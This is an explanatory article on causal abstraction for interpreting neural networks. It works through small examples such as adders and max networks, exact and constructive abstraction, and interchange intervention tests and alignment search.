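# Which behaviors of a neural network survive in a high-level causal description of it

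## What does it mean to describe a neural network by a simpler causal model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections. A person can inspect every parameter and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. One way to explain the network is to propose a much smaller model, with a few variables that a person can name, and check whether it describes what happens inside the network. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a model is right. Its basic idea is that changing a variable in the small model should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

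### A network is already a causal model

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. It usually does this by taking a weighted sum and then applying a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same activations.

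A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if the first bulb is on, the second is on, or light comes from elsewhere. Running the model means setting the variables that depend on no others, then computing the rest from them. Intervening on it means replacing a variable's mechanism and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. The replacement can be a constant. For example, removing the first bulb fixes its variable at "off", whatever the switch is doing, and the unchanged rule for light in the room then uses that value. The replacement can also be a new rule, as when an electrician rewires a lamp to follow a timer.

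By this definition, a neural network is already a causal model, with its activations as the variables and its weighted sums as the mechanisms. The model can be more or less detailed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) treats a language model as a causal model by picking one layer and one position in the text. Every neuron there is a variable, everything earlier in the network is the rule that computes those variables from the input, and everything later is the rule that computes the output.

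A neural network differs from most other things that people model causally because an experimenter can read any activation exactly and overwrite it with any value. Nobody can set the air pressure at every point in a storm or record every cell in a brain. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the standard obstacle to causal inference, unobservable causes, therefore does not arise. The difficulty is finding the regularities worth stating.

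### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, all of which can be illustrated with the example of a headache.

At the lowest level, seeing, we ask whether people who took an aspirin tend to feel better an hour later than people who did not, which we can answer from records. At the next level, doing, we ask whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Records can mislead us here, because if people take aspirin only when the pain is bad, those who take it may recover less often than the rest even though the drug helps. We can avoid this problem by assigning aspirin at random in an experiment. At the top level, imagining, we ask whether the aspirin I took was the reason my headache went away. A trial on other people can't settle this for my case,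 and I can't have the same headache again without the pill.

Pearl's levels form a hierarchy because a model that answers questions at one level can also answer questions at the levels below it, but not necessarily those above. A model that can say what would have happened in a particular case can also predict the effects of actions, and a model that predicts the effects of actions can also predict what an onlooker will observe. Observations, however many, don't determine the effect of an action without further assumptions. Working out what would have happened in one past case requires some knowledge of the mechanisms, even with unlimited experiments.

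All three levels apply to a network. Seeing means running many inputs and recording which activations occur with which outputs. Doing means overwriting an activation. Imagining means taking one input and its output, and asking what the output would have been if a certain activation had been different. A network is far easier to study this way than a patient, because its mechanisms are known and an experimenter can rerun the same case with one thing changed, as long as any random choices are held fixed. These advantages apply only to the full network. A small model standing in for it might predict every observation correctly but be wrong about interventions, or be right about interventions on average but wrong about a single case.

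### Why a complete account is not yet an explanation

Even when everything about a network is open to inspection, there is still something to explain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) approaches this point through a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can record a brain at any level of detail during a task and alter its activity with unlimited precision. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that we would still be a long way from understanding thought. We are in roughly this situation with artificial networks.

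Rubenstein and colleagues use the example of a liter of gas, which contains around 10²² molecules. A model that followed every molecule would be complete, but useless to someone who wants to know how heating the gas changes its pressure. Temperature and pressure are the right variables for that question. People ask similarly high-level questions about neural networks. The Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of this research includes questions such as whether a model copes with a certain kind of input, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy. The network's weights contain the answers in some sense, but nobody can find them by reading a list of weights.

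So the explanation has to be simpler than the network, which is risky because simple stories are easy to invent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

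They also describe an imaginary system that highlights the "important" words in a text. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. So we can't test whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps users. Nor can we test this by asking people to judge the explanation's quality, since a person who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model.

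Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, and the method gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, but the network did not use it.

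### A network that adds three numbers

We can state all this precisely with an even simpler adder, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced in their 2021 paper. In the Stanford AI Lab's version, the network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three neurons. It receives three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and outputs their sum without error.

One hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, keeps *z* separately, and then adds *z* to the sum. As a causal model, this hypothesis has an intermediate variable S₁ = *x* + *y*, a variable *w* that copies *z*, and an output S₂ = S₁ + *w*. This causal model is the high-level model, and the network, with its individual activations, is the low-level model.

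As it stands the hypothesis is about addition in general. To make it a claim about this network one has to add an alignment, which specifies two things: which activations correspond to which high-level variable, and how their values translate. Suppose the weights are such that the first hidden neuron computes *z*, the second computes *x* + *z*, and the third computes 2*x* + 2*y*. Suppose also that the output neuron adds the first activation to half of the third and gives the second a weight of zero. Then the following alignment fits:

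| High-level variable | Its mechanism | Where it sits in the network | How the value translates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | *x* + *y* | third hidden neuron | halve the activation |
| *w* | *z* | first hidden neuron | unchanged |
| S₂ | S₁ + *w* | output neuron | unchanged |

The second hidden neuron corresponds to nothing in the simpler causal model, because nothing later in the network uses it. Someone who looked only at correlations would still find *x* + *z* there with perfect accuracy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues make this objection to probing, the practice of training a second, small model to read some quantity out of a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity is present, which is an answer at the level of seeing, but not whether the network uses it.

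Translations can be less direct than halving. In a thirteen-variable network that Geiger, Harding and Icard work through, one high-level variable corresponds to a pair of neurons and is 1 exactly when their activations are equal, so neither neuron alone determines it.

A second network has two hidden neurons, one that computes *x* and another that computes *y* + *z*, and its output adds them. It gives the same answer as the first network on every possible input, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can tell the two apart. But the hypothesis is false of the second network, because its hidden layer doesn't determine *x* + *y*. If the activations are 1 and 5, for example, *y* could be 2 or 3, so *x* + *y* could be 3 or 4.

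Trained networks differ in this way too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Two of the networks performed the same task with 99% and 97% accuracy, but a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, was enough to carry the answer in one network, while the other needed five.

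The two adders respond differently to interventions. On the input 1, 3, 5, the high-level model computes S₁ = 4 and outputs 9. If we set S₁ to 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, the output becomes 14. In the first network, the matching intervention sets the third hidden neuron to 18, and the output is also 5 + 9 = 14. In the second network, the only intermediate sum is *y* + *z*. Setting that neuron to 11, its value on 4, 5, 6, gives 1 + 11 = 12. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, gives the general condition that interventions on the high-level description have the same causal effects as interventions on the low-level system.

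The variable S₁ loses information, since it is 5 whether *x* and *y* are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. This does no harm in the adder because the later steps depend only on the total. In other cases a total can be a bad variable. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials of diets that changed it found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol includes both LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise it equally and have opposite effects on the heart. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite result unless we specify how it is done. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the general rule that variables should not be merged into their sum if settings with the same sum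 lead to different outcomes.

### Where the idea comes from

People sought to describe minds at a level between their physical parts and their outward behavior before modern neural networks existed. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries the algorithm out. Philosophers had long been asking when a physical system implements an algorithm, and had found that loose criteria let almost anything count. Research on causal models supplied a precise vocabulary. Rubenstein and colleagues defined in 2017 when one causal model is an exact transformation of another, meaning that interventions have corresponding effects in both. Beckers and Halpern objected that this definition also relates models that differ in important ways, and proposed a series of stricter ones. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020),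 in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used such interventions to test whether the language network BERT follows a short algorithm for judging whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". On large subsets of their examples, BERT responded to interventions as the algorithm would. The 2021 paper with the adder connected such experiments to Beckers and Halpern's theory. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory to high-level variables that are spread over many overlapping activations, which is how networks often seem to store concepts.

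### The question in both directions

If a small model passes the test, matching the network under the interventions tried so far, it should reproduce the network's outputs and its responses to those interventions. It is less clear whether the small model preserves the network's other properties. For example, two activations may carry no information about each other once a third is known, but the same may not be true of the high-level variables that represent them. The small model may also give the wrong answer about what would have happened in a particular case. And if the network behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, a five-variable summary of it may not.

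Conversely, we can ask which properties of the small model must be true of the network. People who use such a model to judge whether a system is safe rely on the answer, and it is easy to infer too much from the diagram. In the model of the adder, S₁ does not depend on *z*. Suppose we change the network slightly so that S₁ corresponds to two neurons, one computing 2*x* + 2*y* as before and the other holding a copy of *z* that nothing later uses. The translation ignores the copy and every intervention on S₁ still has the right effect, so the small model remains correct. But the part of the network that stands for S₁ now does depend on *z*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues accept this consequence. On their account, the missing arrow from *z* to S₁ establishes that information about *z* plays no causal role at that location, and a densely connected network can have a sparsely connected abstraction.

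Researchers disagree about how much a match under intervention proves. Sutter and colleagues argue that a high-level variable must match the network under intervention to be faithful, but that some variables match even though the network doesn't use them when it runs normally.

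## What does an exact abstraction guarantee?

The adder and its small model both gave 14 when an experimenter set S₁ to 9, but one such agreement proves little. An exact abstraction must agree with the network under every intervention in a stated set, and it guarantees nothing about other interventions. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends largely on which interventions the set includes.

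### Two routes to one result

Rubenstein and colleagues call the basic relation an exact transformation. It needs two translations. The value map, written τ (tau), takes a complete list of the network's values and returns the values of the high-level variables. The intervention map, written ω (omega), takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, give the condition for deterministic models in one equation. With L for the low-level model, H for the high-level model and i for an intervention, it is:

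τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L_i is the network with intervention i in place, and "Solve" means the values of all the variables after the model has run. To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the high-level model, and run that model. Both sides must give the same high-level values for every intervention that ω translates.

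In the adder, if i sets the third hidden neuron to 18 on the inputs 1, 3, 5, then ω(i) sets S₁ to 9 on the same inputs. The condition requires both routes to agree on every high-level variable, not only the output, and here both end at S₁ = 9, *w* = 5 and S₂ = 14. Rubenstein and colleagues work with random variables, so their version compares probability distributions over the high-level values instead of single values.

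The intervention map must meet two further conditions. Every high-level intervention in the set must be the translation of at least one intervention on the network; otherwise, the high-level model would describe the effects of experiments that nobody could carry out. The map must also preserve the ordering of interventions, so that if one network intervention does everything another does and more, the same is true of their translations.

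Rubenstein and colleagues show what goes wrong without the second condition. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies at random, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1. Setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. If ω translates these interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the high-level model predicts the result of each one correctly. But an experimenter who has made the first intervention can reach the second by also setting X₁ to 0, whereas in the high-level model they would have to undo the first intervention. Someone using the high-level model to plan a series of interventions would therefore go wrong.

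Exact transformations can also be chained. If a ten-variable model exactly describes a network, and a three-variable model exactly describes the ten-variable one, then the three-variable model exactly describes the network under the interventions that both steps translate.

### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern support their objection to this definition with an extreme case. Any two causal models, even two with nothing in common, are exact transformations of each other if each starts from a single fixed state and the only intervention allowed is the one that changes nothing. This is because τ can send every setting of the first model to the one state that the second model reaches, and another map can do the same in the other direction.

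Their first repair requires a match for every probability distribution over the starting conditions, which they call a uniform transformation. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring a match in each starting condition separately. A network's starting conditions are its inputs, so a description that fails on some inputs is now rejected even if those inputs have probability zero.

A second loophole comes from choosing τ and ω independently. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, but the two variables are unrelated in the second. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs these interventions, the models always agree, and again each counts as a description of the other. But τ leaves all values unchanged, so ω should translate "set X₁" as "set X₁", and under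 that translation the models disagree about X₂.

Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. For example, one intervention fixes the adder's third hidden neuron at 18. Applying τ to every complete setting of the network in which that neuron is 18 gives exactly the high-level settings in which S₁ is 9, so the intervention translates as "set S₁ to 9". If the translated settings don't correspond to any high-level intervention in this way, the network intervention has no translation.

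They also require every high-level setting to be the translation of some low-level setting. This excludes a model that has an extra switch, which τ always sets to 1, and that behaves arbitrarily when the switch is at 0. The settings with the switch at 0 would have no counterpart in the system being described. A description that meets all these requirements is a τ-abstraction.

A τ-abstraction can still have variables that can't be set independently. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100 by 100 pixel grid and a high-level model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500, and no intervention on pixels can fix the first count and leave the second free to take any value. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a smaller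 example, in which two binary variables describe one four-valued variable, so setting that variable always fixes both binary variables.

A strong abstraction excludes these cases, because every high-level intervention must have a counterpart in the low-level model. The two models must also agree under every low-level intervention that has a translation. An example from Beckers and Halpern fails this second requirement. They describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass, and then summarize it by its kinetic and potential energy. If only the mass is set, varying velocity and height can still produce every combination of energies, so the rule for deriving ω translates the intervention as "do nothing". But doubling the mass with velocity and height unchanged doubles both energies, so the summary is not a strong abstraction. It is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions allowed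 are those that set all three quantities together.

The last and strictest notion is constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into separate groups. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group, and one further group, possibly empty, holds the variables that the description leaves out. Two high-level variables therefore cannot depend on the same activations. The alignments in the adder have this form.

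Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, doubted this. He withdrew his first counterexample, a fluid as a description of its particles, and then proposed a model that shuffles its own variables. A version with three variables, a switch and two slots, is enough. The slots hold the numbers *a* and *b*, in that order if the switch is at 0 and in reverse if it is at 1. The high-level model has only the variables *a* and *b*, and τ uses the switch's value to match each to its slot. An experimenter can set *a* alone by fixing the switch and then the slot that holds *a*. All the conditions for a strong abstraction hold, but both high-level variables depend on the switch and on both slots, so the low-level variables can't be divided into a separate group for each. Any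 technical conditions that rescue the conjecture would have to exclude models like this one.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives a different counterexample that is closer to neural networks, where concepts often lie along directions that involve several neurons. If one concept is the sum of two activations and the other is their difference, fixing neurons at constants can't set the sum while leaving the difference free, so the abstraction isn't strong under the original definition. Geiger and colleagues handle such concepts by first rewriting the activations in new coordinates, for example with a rotation learned from data. This loses no information, and each concept can then have its own group of coordinates.

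### Three ways to lose detail

A constructive abstraction is simpler than the network because it leaves out detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

Dropping a variable removes it from the model and connects its causes directly to its effects. If the network computes *B* from *A* and then *C* from *B*, dropping *B* leaves a single rule that computes *C* from *A*. The remaining variables behave as before, but the model no longer represents what would happen if *B* were different. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without feedback loops, dropping a variable is always exact if no intervention in the set acts on it directly. Definitions of abstraction differ on whether variables may be dropped. Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, notes that Otsuka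 and Saigo's version requires every low-level variable to go into some high-level variable, while Rischel's lets the modeler declare some of them irrelevant.

Englberger and Dhami don't allow a description to drop a variable that affects two others, because those two would stay correlated with nothing in the diagram to explain it. Rubenstein and colleagues do allow this, but they then have to let the background noise in the two affected variables be correlated. Dropping a hidden neuron from a description of a deterministic network doesn't create this problem as long as the description keeps the inputs, since they determine the neuron's value.

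*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) illustrates the other two operations with an example that Beckers and Halpern also use. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition after a campaign runs one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote and one for the total. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and the total with a variable for whether the petition passes.

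Merging variables turns 33 separate votes into one variable whose value is the complete list of 33 votes. This step keeps every value but rules out interventions on only part of a group. Someone can still set all 33 votes together, but "make voter 3 vote yes" no longer has a translation. Merging can also introduce loops. In the chain from *A* to *B* to *C*, merging *A* and *C* produces a variable that both influences *B* and depends on it.

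Merging values then replaces the list of 33 votes with the number of yes votes. This is harmless because the outcome of the petition depends only on that number. If voter 3's vote counted double, the same number of yes votes could lead to different outcomes, which is also the problem with using total cholesterol as a variable.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects in the high-level model's terms. In their example of a violation, an analyst has data on two cheap insurance plans and an expensive one, and merges the cheap ones. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is ambiguous.

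The condition is hard to verify when the true mechanisms are unknown, and compressing data without regard to it will probably violate it. Xia and Bareinboim address violations by letting a high-level intervention stand for a random choice among the low-level values it covers. In their example, one company offers the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one. If the random choice follows those proportions, a claim on a cheap plan from that company succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The description is consistent again, but it now gives only an average, so we can no longer use it to work out what happens under a particular plan.

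### Two descriptions of a network that finds the maximum

All three operations appear in a small network that Geiger and colleagues use as an example. It takes two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs the larger. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network computes:

- Y₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- Y₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂
- Z = (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) / 2

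At most one of Y₁ and Y₂ is positive, and their sum is the distance between the inputs. Adding this distance to the sum of the inputs gives twice the larger input, and the last step halves that. On the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are 0, 4 and 6, and the output is 5.

A natural description of this network has a single intermediate variable, Y\*, which is 1 if *x*₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*₁ if Y\* is 1 and *x*₂ if Y\* is 0. To obtain this description, Geiger and colleagues drop Y₃, combine Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, and merge the pair's values into two, according to whether Y₁ is positive. (They print the test as Y₁ ≥ 0, but every ReLU output passes that, so it has to be Y₁ > 0.) The description gives the right output on every pair of inputs.

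If we keep the inputs at 1 and 5 but set Y₁ to 3 and Y₂ to 0, the network outputs (3 + 0 + 6) / 2 = 4.5. Since Y₁ is positive, the intervention translates as "set Y\* to 1", and the description outputs *x*₁, which is 1. The network produces this pair of activations without any intervention when the inputs are 4 and 1.

A better rule for the output would not help. If Y₁ is 1 instead of 3, the network gives 3.5, but Y\* is still 1 and the inputs are still 1 and 5. No rule that uses only those three values can return both 4.5 and 3.5, so the description violates the abstract invariance condition. It is also wrong about what the network can do. With the inputs at 1 and 5, Y₃ contributes 3 to the output, so no nonnegative values of Y₁ and Y₂ could bring the output down to 1.

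Geiger and colleagues nevertheless state that the result of the three operations is "a construction abstraction of the initial model", evidently meaning "constructive". By their own definition it isn't, since the intervention "set Y₁ to 3 and Y₂ to 0" has a translation and the two models give different results for it. The error arises when they merge the values. Before that step, the output is (Y₁ + Y₂ + *x*₁ + *x*₂) / 2, which depends on the size of Y₁. Without an intervention, when *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, Y₁ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the formula simplifies to *x*₁. That substitution is no longer valid after an intervention on Y₁.

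A second description keeps only the size of the difference between the two numbers, not its direction. Let Y\* be Y₁ + Y₂, the distance between the numbers, and let the output be (Y\* + *x*₁ + *x*₂) / 2. Setting Y₁ to 3 and Y₂ to 0 now translates to setting the distance to 3, and the description gives (3 + 1 + 5) / 2 = 4.5, as the network does. The table compares the models with the inputs held at 1 and 5.

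| Y₁ and Y₂ | Network | Which number is larger | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone (0 and 4) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| set to 3 and 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| set to 1 and 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| set to 0 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

We can't tell the two descriptions apart from the first row, or from any other pair of inputs. In the last row, the intervention doesn't change the answer to "which number is larger?", so the first description predicts no change in the output, but the output falls from 5 to 4. The distance description correctly predicts the output whatever values we give the pair, because the output step uses only their sum.

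The last step of this network adds half the distance between the two inputs to their average, rather than selecting one of them. This is somewhat surprising, because the activations do show which input is larger, and most people would explain a maximum as "find out which number is larger, then output it."

Neither description covers interventions on Y₃. If we leave Y₁ and Y₂ alone and set Y₃ to 20, the network outputs (0 + 4 + 20) / 2 = 12. The distance description has no variable for Y₃, so it still gives 5. Anyone who needs to intervene on Y₃ can keep it as a variable and compute the output as (Y\* + Y₃) / 2.

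If we apply the rule for deriving ω from τ strictly, the distance description fails in this case, rather than just not covering it. Fixing Y₃ leaves every high-level setting possible, just as fixing the mass left every combination of energies possible, so the rule translates it as "do nothing". The same happens if we set only Y₁ to 0, because the distance can still take any value, depending on Y₂. Under this strict reading, a description may drop a variable only if changing it makes no difference to the variables that remain, which is true of the unused neuron in the adder but not of Y₃.

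Lorenz and Tull define constructive abstraction by comparing only interventions that set whole groups of variables. Under their definition, the distance description is a constructive abstraction of the network. The description that records which number is larger still fails, because setting Y₁ and Y₂ together sets a whole group and is therefore one of the interventions compared.

### What the guarantee covers

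An exact abstraction guarantees the values of the variables it retains, including the output if it retains that, under every intervention that has a translation. Because the intervention map preserves order, the small model can also guide a series of interventions in which each adds to the last. These guarantees follow from the definition once someone has established the match.

The guarantee covers the ordinary running of the network only if the allowed interventions include "do nothing" and it translates as "do nothing" in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern give an example where this condition fails. The low-level model has three unrelated binary variables, and the high-level model has two, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". In the high-level model, these two variables are unrelated, which is wrong whenever X₃ varies, since X₃ affects both. However, if every allowed intervention fixes X₃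 at 0, the high-level model is a correct τ-abstraction, but it describes the system only while X₃ is held at 0. Lorenz and Tull exclude such cases from their version of strong abstraction by requiring the unmodified low-level model to correspond to the unmodified high-level one.

The definition does not guarantee that a description preserves the values of dropped variables or the differences between values it merges. The distance description is correct, but we can't determine from Y\* which input was larger, although we could from Y₁ and Y₂. This loss is acceptable if we only want to predict the output, but not if we want to know what information the network holds.

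Interventions without a translation can matter in practice, since disabling a single neuron is one of the most common experiments on a network. If we disable Y₁ by setting it to 0, no single setting of Y\* reproduces the effect on all inputs. On the inputs 5 and 1, the output drops from 5 to 3, and the distance description gives the same result when Y\* is set to 0. On the inputs 1 and 5, Y₁ is already 0, so the output stays at 5, but setting Y\* to 0 would again give 3.

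## How do interchange interventions test an abstraction?

To compare a network with a small model, an experimenter has to set the same high-level variable in both. For the network that finds a maximum, we could work out by hand which activations to set. In a language model, nobody knows which activation values stand for "S₁ is 9", let alone for "these two phrases contradict each other". Interchange interventions avoid this problem by copying activations from another run. To set S₁ to 9, the experimenter runs the network on an input for which S₁ should be 9, then copies the resulting activations into the original run.

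### One swap, step by step

The test needs a high-level model, an alignment for one of its variables, and two inputs, called the base and the source. It has five steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the aligned activations.
2. Run the network on the base, and overwrite the aligned activations with the recorded ones.
3. Let the run finish and note the output.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model: find the variable's value on the source, then run the model on the base with the variable set to that value.
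5. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger and colleagues test the adder with the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6. In the high-level model, S₁ is 9 on the source and *w* is 3 on the base, so the output after the swap is 12. In the network, the third hidden neuron is 18 on the source. Copying that value into the base run, where the first hidden neuron is 3, gives 3 + 18/2 = 12. The outputs agree, and we could run the test without knowing that the activation has to be halved.

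This pair of inputs doesn't rule out the other adder, whose hidden neurons compute *x* and *y* + *z*. If we align S₁ with the neuron for *y* + *z*, the swap gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. This coincidence occurs whenever *x* and *z* change by the same amount between base and source. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, it happens for 6.7% of all ordered pairs. Aligning S₁ with the neuron for *x*, or with both neurons, raises the agreement only to 10%. A network that always adds correctly can therefore fail the test on almost every pair, but discovering this takes many pairs.

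### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. In slightly simplified notation:

IIA = (1/N²) Σ_b Σ_s [ H(b, V ← s) = κ(L(b, A ← s)) ]

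N is the number of inputs, V is the high-level variable and A is the set of activations aligned with it. The arrow means "takes the value it has on the source". The function κ (kappa) translates the network's output into the high-level model's terms, for example by picking the most probable answer. The square bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 otherwise. If a swap takes the values of *k* variables from *k* different sources, the average runs over N^(k+1) combinations instead.

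When the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces the activations with themselves and changes nothing. The bracket then compares only the network's normal output with the high-level model's output. If the high-level model always gives the correct answer, IIA on these pairs is ordinary accuracy. But these are only N of the N² pairs, so a network can have perfect accuracy and a low IIA.

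Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network takes *p* and *q*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output true only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons compute 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that the first neuron stands for *p* and the second for *q*. To test this with the base input "false, true" and the source input "true, false", we replace the first neuron's value on the base with its value on the source. The same swap in the high-level model makes both *p* and *q* true, so that model outputs true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and outputs false. Six of the 32 possible swaps, 16 for each neuron, fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%.

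That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these swaps shouldn't change the answer. A network that gave the right answer on every base, and whose output never changed under a swap, would score 75%. To interpret an IIA, we need to know what this baseline would score on the same pairs.

### An early test on language

In the 2021 paper with the adder, Geiger and colleagues also tested two networks on a difficult language task. Each example is a pair of sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and the network must predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The high-level model is a tree that finds the relation between corresponding words, then combines these into relations between phrases and finally between the sentences. They tested the tree one node at a time, so each hypothesis had a single intermediate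 variable, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences.

One network was BERT, which reached 88.5% accuracy on test sentences. The other was an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence, which reached 99.4% in training but only 46.3% in testing. For each node and each candidate location in the network, the experimenters took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and performed all one million swaps. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap agreed in both directions, rather than reporting an average. They required at least one swap in the set to change the high-level model's answer, because otherwise a network could match by ignoring the swaps.

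For almost all nodes, they found such a set covering a substantial share of the examples in BERT, but the sets in the LSTM were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the objects was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations, although probes trained to read off the same relation succeeded at nearly every one.

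The contrast between the networks is good evidence, since both went through the same search. The result for BERT alone is weaker evidence. The experimenters chose the sets because their members agreed, so we can't infer from them which new sentences BERT would handle the same way. And because they tested each node in a separate model, the results don't show that BERT follows the tree as a whole.

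### Concepts that lie across several neurons

All these swaps copy whole neurons, which works only if each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how the test can fail when variables share neurons. Its example is another network that computes whether *p* and *q* are both true. The network's hidden neurons are *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8.

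The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base input "false, true" and (0.60, 1.28) for the source input "true, true". Replacing the base's value of *p* with the source's should give "true". But if we copy *h*₁ from the source into the base, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

The network does store *p* and *q* separately, but in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". Every swap succeeds with this alignment. The hypothesis was right, and the earlier failure came from the choice of coordinates.

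This procedure of rotating, copying some coordinates and rotating back is a distributed interchange intervention. For a list of activations *h*, we can write it as:

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

R is a matrix whose *k* columns are orthogonal directions. Rᵀ*h* gives the coordinates of *h* along those directions, and multiplying by R turns a change in the coordinates back into a change in the activations. The part of *h* orthogonal to those directions keeps its base value. Geiger and colleagues introduced the operation without defining the kind of abstraction it tests. Lorenz and Tull later defined that kind of abstraction and proved that a constructive abstraction of the rotated network is a strong abstraction, in their sense, of the original network.

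### Learning the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it from examples. The experimenter chooses a layer, a position in the text and a number of coordinates, and starts with an arbitrary rotation. For each training pair, the high-level model supplies the answer that the swap ought to produce. The network then performs the distributed swap with the current rotation, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its output and the required answer, which is large when the network gives that answer a low probability:

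Loss(R) = Σ_b Σ_s CE( L(b, R ← s), H(b, V ← s) )

Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the high-level model's rules stay fixed, so training changes only the alignment.

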